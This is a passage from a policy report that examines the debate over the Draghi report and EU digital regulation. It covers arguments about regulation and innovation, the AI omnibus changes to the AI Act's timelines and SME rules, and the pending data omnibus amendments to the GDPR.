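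The example supports Bradford's view that digital law is not the main obstacle, but the other obstacles are mostly regulation too. They are national rules about who may practise law, and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act created them. Garicano, Holmström and Petit (2025) argue in *The Constitution of Innovation* that the EU has abandoned economic integration, its core task, for a "regulation-first approach". If they are right, the digital laws may have done harm that no compliance study would measure, by taking political effort away from the single market.

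### Does regulation create trust?

Some defenders argue that regulation speeds up innovation. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) make this case against Draghi by name in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. They argue that customers are more willing to use AI they trust, and that developers can invest with more confidence if they know what the law will require. A hospital, for example, might buy a diagnostic system sooner if the law guaranteed that someone had tested it. The AI Act's sandboxes are meant to help developers, since a company that follows its agreed plan in good faith can't be fined under the Act for mistakes made during testing.

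The evidence is mostly by analogy. In 1959, an air passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. In recent years, the risk in the United States and the EU has been about 1 in 29 million. Eguiluz and colleagues credit increasingly strict safety rules for this improvement. But aircraft and air traffic control also improved, and the figures measure safety, not the pace of invention. Still, aviation shows that an industry can innovate for decades under heavy regulation.

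Their example from medicine supports their case less clearly. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, the United States required rigorous clinical trials for new drugs in 1962. Hardly anyone would now give up those trials, but in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) cite a well-known economic study of the same law to warn that such rules can delay innovations or keep them off the market.

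Eguiluz and colleagues also rely on the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, who argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can push companies to innovate. Economists distinguish three versions of it:

- In the narrow version, regulation changes the direction of innovation without necessarily producing more of it.
- The weak version holds that regulation triggers some innovations that would not otherwise have happened.
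- According to the strong version, the gains exceed the cost of compliance, so companies become more productive overall.

Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence for the first two versions but say the strong version, which would answer Draghi, is still disputed. They also find very little research on whether any of the versions apply to digital rules. Amazon, Microsoft and several European regulators supported their project, but Meyers and de Streel reject general deregulation as firmly as the idea that regulation is inherently good for innovation.

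They argue that regulation encourages innovation only if companies have something better to switch to. Carbon pricing encouraged innovation because renewable energy was becoming a realistic alternative, and without that alternative it would have worked mostly as a tax. An AI developer who can't lawfully use web data may have no good substitute.

The GDPR offers a more direct test, because the EU hoped it would create a European industry in privacy technology. Eguiluz and colleagues credit it with stimulating differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to hide individuals, and federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Researchers had introduced both before the GDPR applied, in 2006 and 2016 respectively, though the law may well have increased demand for them. But according to Meyers and de Streel, the United States now leads the field,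 largely because of its risk capital and flexible labour law.

Bradford's main example has the same weakness. In 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. This cost Meta billions of dollars a year, while Apple's advertising revenue rose sharply. Privacy can clearly be profitable, but both companies are American, and she accepts that Apple was following a business strategy as well as responding to EU law.

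The argument that regulation provides legal certainty is better, at least when the rules are uniform. In the early 1990s the EU required mobile networks to use a single standard, GSM, while several standards competed in the United States. Meyers and de Streel say the single standard helped Nokia and Ericsson become global leaders. But this example supports Draghi's complaint about fragmentation as much as it supports his opponents. A law also creates certainty only if companies can tell what it requires, and Draghi says AI developers often can't.

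### Critics who want other remedies

In *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024), published two days after the report, Bruegel argues that Draghi misjudged the digital economy. It criticises him for measuring digital industries so narrowly that they make up only 5.5% of the EU's GDP, although businesses of every kind use digital technology. In its view, this led him to concentrate on telecoms, chips and data centres. Draghi blames European cloud providers' weakness partly on expensive electricity and property, but American companies pay the same prices when they build in Europe. Their advantage is the software and business services that come with their cloud.

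Bruegel also doubts Draghi's plan for public computing power, because the cost of training leading models may soon exceed what EU budgets can afford. It would rather develop private venture capital, and it says companies can build industry-specific models on existing open-source ones. It largely agrees with Draghi on regulation, and says that applying the GDPR more simply and uniformly would do much to reduce costs for digital start-ups.

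The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, wants far more deregulation. In *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach*, ITIF says the EU should ideally rescind the AI Act and write narrow rules for each sector, though it admits this is politically impossible. It also opposes special treatment for small companies, such as lower fines and simpler documentation. It argues that if a rule is too onerous for them, the EU should drop it for everyone.

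That doesn't quite follow, because fixed costs burden small companies most and a large company can harm far more people. But ITIF has found a tension in Draghi's proposals, since he blames size thresholds for keeping companies small yet recommends more of them. Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and two colleagues have found that companies hesitate to invest when hiring more people would bring more regulation. The European Law Institute's proposal reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because its levels depend on both the risk of the processing and the size of the company.

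Aghion also warned the Brussels Economic Forum in May 2026 that excessive regulation could end up strengthening the technology giants it is supposed to restrain (Jegelevicius, 2026, *Brussels Economic Forum 2026*). The research on the GDPR makes this plausible, since small companies lost more from the law than large ones. But Aghion, like Draghi, wanted much more than lighter rules, and called for more venture capital, larger EU research budgets and a European version of DARPA, the American defence agency that funds high-risk research.

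Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the AI Act's high-risk rules excessive, calls the changes in the EU's later AI omnibus "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Bradford's thesis would fail if researchers showed that digital rules explained half of the gap with the United States. Researchers could also test the claim that exemptions keep companies small, and the claim that regulation builds trust, for instance by checking whether people use AI more once they know that the law protects them.

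No such finding would refute Kuner's argument, because he never claimed that the GDPR had little economic cost. How much growth to give up for privacy is a question of values, although the Charter limits how far the EU can weaken privacy protections. The trade unionist Isabelle Schömann took a similar position at the Brussels forum, where, Jegelevicius reports, she said that Europeans should not compromise fundamental rights in pursuit of technological leadership.

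Some of the disagreement is about what counts as innovation. Eguiluz and colleagues count only responsible innovation, so a product that violates people's rights doesn't qualify, however new or profitable it is. By that definition, regulation that stops such products can't reduce innovation. Draghi uses the word in its ordinary economic sense, so the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the AI Act harms innovation.

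Draghi wanted to pause the rules for high-risk AI until their drawbacks were clearer. Eguiluz and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology is easiest to change early on, when its harms are hardest to foresee, and may be too entrenched to change by the time they are obvious. Both sides are arguing from a lack of evidence, but they disagree about whether it would be worse to burden products that would have been harmless or to let harmful ones spread.

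## What has the EU changed since the report?

By early December 2026 the EU had amended the AI Act but not the GDPR. The AI Act's high-risk rules will start later than planned and be somewhat less demanding for smaller companies. The changes to data protection law, which Draghi demanded in his 2025 speech, are still pending in the European Parliament.

### From the report to the digital omnibus

The Commission's main response was *A Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (2025), a plan for its five-year term published on 29 January 2025. Von der Leyen called it "basically the translation of the Draghi report", with ideas from Enrico Letta's report on the single market (IEU Monitoring, 2025). It shares Draghi's three aims, which are to close the innovation gap, combine decarbonisation with competitiveness and reduce dependence on other countries. Simplification is one of the measures meant to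 support all three. The Commission promised to cut administrative costs by 25% for all companies and 35% for SMEs, whereas Draghi had suggested up to 50% for SMEs.

In May 2025 the Commission proposed a small change to the GDPR, which requires organisations to keep a written record of what personal data they use, why, and who receives it. Companies with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, but not for regular processing such as payroll, so almost all of them must still keep a record. The proposal would raise the limit to 750 employees and require records only for processing that is likely to pose a high risk. This would make the exemption usable, but companies' other duties under the GDPR would stay the same. Draghi judged this relief far too little that September.

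The digital omnibus, a package of two proposed regulations, goes much further. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission asked the public for evidence on 16 September 2025, the day of Draghi's speech. It presented the package on 19 November. The AI omnibus amended the AI Act, and the data omnibus would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and several other data laws.

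In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission said the package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The figure of €150 billion a year in the same announcement is for a separate proposal on digital company identities. The Commission also estimates the package's savings at €1.2 billion a year, so €5 billion is about four years' worth. It usually makes such estimates by multiplying the staff time a duty takes by wages and by the number of companies affected. This method leaves out any harm that relaxing the duty might do to the people it protects. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the calculation "overly simplistic" and "one-sided".

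The total now looks optimistic, because the data omnibus can't take effect before 2027. The digital omnibus would also supply only about 3% of the €37.5 billion a year that the Commission wants to save companies across all EU law. The Commission had found a little over €18 billion of that by the time Eunews reported on its progress. The digital omnibus would offset less than a tenth of the annual cost that Demirer and colleagues attribute to the GDPR.

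### The AI omnibus

Lawmakers had to hurry because most rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote on EU laws, reached a provisional deal on 7 May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council followed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

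| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring or credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one working sandbox per member state, alone or shared | August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
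| Ban on "nudifier" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give late technical standards as the main reason for the delay. Such standards turn general duties, such as accuracy or human oversight, into specifications that engineers can follow, and a company that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The Commission originally wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that standards and tools were ready, with a delay of up to 16 months, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but companies will face the same problem again if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

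The delay will permanently exempt some products from the high-risk rules, which cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A recruitment program first sold in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale without ever meeting the rules, and so can later copies of the same version. Developers update most software often, so the number of products that stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

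SMEs and "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees, can now fill in a simplified form for their technical documentation. Mid-caps also get the lower ceiling on fines that SMEs already had. The most valuable change is probably that any SME can now use a simplified version of the costly quality management system, unless it has "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Previously, only companies with fewer than ten employees could. A start-up may not qualify if a larger company owns a quarter of its shares. The Commission still has to explain which parts an SME can simplify, so nobody knows how much this will save. For mid-caps, growth still brings heavier duties, but at 750 employees instead of 250.

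Several other changes address the overlaps that Draghi complained about:

- **Bias checks.** The exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias now also covers companies that merely use such systems and developers of other AI. They may rely on it only if no other data would work, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards.
- **Machinery.** AI in machines moves out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.
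- **Other products.** By August 2027 the Commission must identify where product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and limit the duplicate duties.
- **Safety components.** AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

Companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their learning.

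One change makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some areas, including critical infrastructure and policing. The change addresses fragmentation, but it mainly helps large companies, because few small ones train their own general-purpose models.

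The ban on nudifier apps, by contrast, adds a rule. It covers AI that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures to prevent it. A user breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to say how regulators will judge whether a general image generator has adequate safeguards.

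Most of the Act is unchanged. The European Commission's *AI Act* still describes four levels of risk, with nine banned practices, up from eight. Hiring and credit software will have to meet essentially the same requirements as before, but at a later date. Developers of general-purpose models still have the same duties, and the computing threshold that Draghi criticised in 2024 has not changed. Duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI have applied since August 2026, as planned.

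### The data omnibus

Three proposals in the data omnibus matter most for AI. The first concerns what counts as personal data. Suppose a hospital pseudonymises patient records by replacing names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to an AI developer. Under the Commission's proposal, the records might not be personal data for the developer if it had no realistic way to identify the patients, even though the hospital could. The GDPR would then not apply when the developer trained AI on them.

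The Council rejected the new definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments kept the present definition and added standards for pseudonymisation. The EU's data protection authorities had also opposed the change. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection at the EU's own institutions, said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

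In its second proposal, the Commission wanted a new article, 88c, to state that companies can rely on "legitimate interest" as the legal ground for developing and operating AI. This ground doesn't require consent, but a company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and check that people's rights don't outweigh it. The authorities already accept that AI training can pass this test, case by case. The new article would address Draghi's complaint about uncertainty over web data more directly than anything else in the package.

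The Council's April 2026 draft rejected this article, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, although the data protection authorities had supported it on condition that it included safeguards. The governments restored it in the position they agreed on 21 October.

Commentators disagree about what the restored article would do. In *AI*, a statement by the Vienna privacy group noyb, founder Max Schrems calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans" because he thinks companies' interests would automatically prevail. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the legal basis as the GDPR's existing Article 6, with a right to object, and calls this basis rather shaky. If Article 6 still requires companies to weigh their interests against people's rights, the change would help developers less than Schrems fears and would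 not give them all the certainty Draghi wanted.

The third proposal deals with sensitive data. The GDPR generally bans processing such data, but a model trained on the web will take some in. The Commission proposed an exception for developers who try to keep sensitive data out and remove what they find. If removing it would take disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the model from revealing it. The Council would also allow sensitive data in training, with further safeguards.

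In other areas the Council cut the package back. The Commission had proposed a single EU portal for reporting security incidents, but the Council prefers one entry point in each country. That would still simplify reporting for a company like the recruitment agency with its three reports, though less so if it operates in several countries. The Council also rejected a browser setting that would have replaced many cookie banners. But it asked the Commission to examine whether the data rules are proportionate for SMEs, which is similar to the study of small companies that Draghi wanted in 2024.

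Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the two can begin only then. Parliament's members have many amendments to work through, and noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and cookie rules alone.

### Too much, too little or too late

Digital-rights groups object to both the substance and the procedure. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the Council's first cuts in March but still asked lawmakers to reject the whole data omnibus. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used GDPR requests to find out what the company knew about them and defend their rights at work.

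The Commission replies that the package keeps a high level of protection, and the Council has already removed the change that alarmed the authorities most. The complaint that the Commission carried out no full impact assessment is harder to answer. The Commission said the changes were technical, but the Jacques Delors Centre says that they are substantive, and that a law which lowers protection without a proper assessment is open to challenge in court. Germany also wanted an assessment first. The August deadline was a reasonable excuse for rushing the AI Act changes, but there was no deadline for changing the GDPR.

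Schrems also argues that the AI article would mainly benefit American companies, which hold decades of Europeans' data and have more capital. This is partly right because European start-ups have no comparable archive. But Meta already trains on Europeans' public posts, citing legitimate interest, and can afford lawyers to defend the practice. A start-up that trains on web data therefore has more to gain from a clear rule than Meta does.

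Businesses mostly want the EU to simplify its rules further. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies, called for "bolder action" beyond AI, data and cybersecurity, according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is retreating from simplification.

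Raposo objects that the AI omnibus delays rules without reforming them. This is largely right for hiring and credit software, but for machinery, and for small companies that need a quality management system, the law does more than postpone the rules.

The package also does little about national differences in enforcement, which Bruegel and most others in the debate want the EU to reduce. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) calls this the package's greatest weakness, because the authorities that have read the GDPR broadly would read its new exemptions narrowly. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, also wants predictable enforcement, but he expects most of the proposals to backfire, because companies invest where they can rely on the rules. He still agrees with Draghi that complexity has grown faster than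 its benefits.

### How much of this is Draghi's doing?

Draghi influenced the EU's agenda. The Commission states in *What the EU does* that its competitiveness work "is guided by the Draghi report and the competitiveness compass". His effect on particular changes is harder to show. Cutting reporting duties by a quarter was Commission policy before his report. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national governments, refers to the new Commission's priorities and to EU leaders' October 2025 call for more simplification. The recitals of the AI omnibus don't mention Draghi.

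In July 2025, before Draghi asked for a delay, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused at the time, then proposed a delay in November, two months after Draghi's speech. Draghi may have made that reversal easier, but the standards were so late that some postponement was likely without him.

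The US government also put pressure on the EU. Vice-president JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over EU digital rules. But the administration's main targets were national digital taxes and the laws on large platforms, which the omnibus barely changes.

Draghi has got part of what he asked for:

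| Draghi's request | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pause the high-risk rules until their drawbacks are clearer | Delay of 12 to 16 months, to fixed dates |
| Judge AI by demonstrated risks, after release | Providers must still show compliance before sale |
| Simplify the GDPR radically | Council position agreed, Parliament's still to come |
| Enforce the GDPR uniformly | Little change |
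| Cut SMEs' reporting duties by up to 50% | Target of 35% |
| Extend SME relief to somewhat larger companies | In force for the AI Act, proposed for GDPR records |
| Harmonise the sandboxes | Common rules to come from the Commission, plus an optional EU sandbox |

The delay will produce little evidence about the high-risk rules' drawbacks, because companies won't have to comply with them in the meantime.

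Estimates of how many of Draghi's recommendations the EU has implemented vary widely. In September 2025 the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank in Brussels, found that the EU had fully implemented 43 of 383, or 11%. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, put the share at 30% in 2026. The EU passed more laws in between, including the AI omnibus, but the definition of success can make just as much difference. The European Policy Innovation Council counted another 77 recommendations as partly implemented, and including them would have raised its 2025 figure to 31%. The data omnibus is not yet law, so one tracker could reasonably count it as progress while another leaves it out. A simple count also gives a new form for SMEs as much weight as hundreds of billions of euros in investment.
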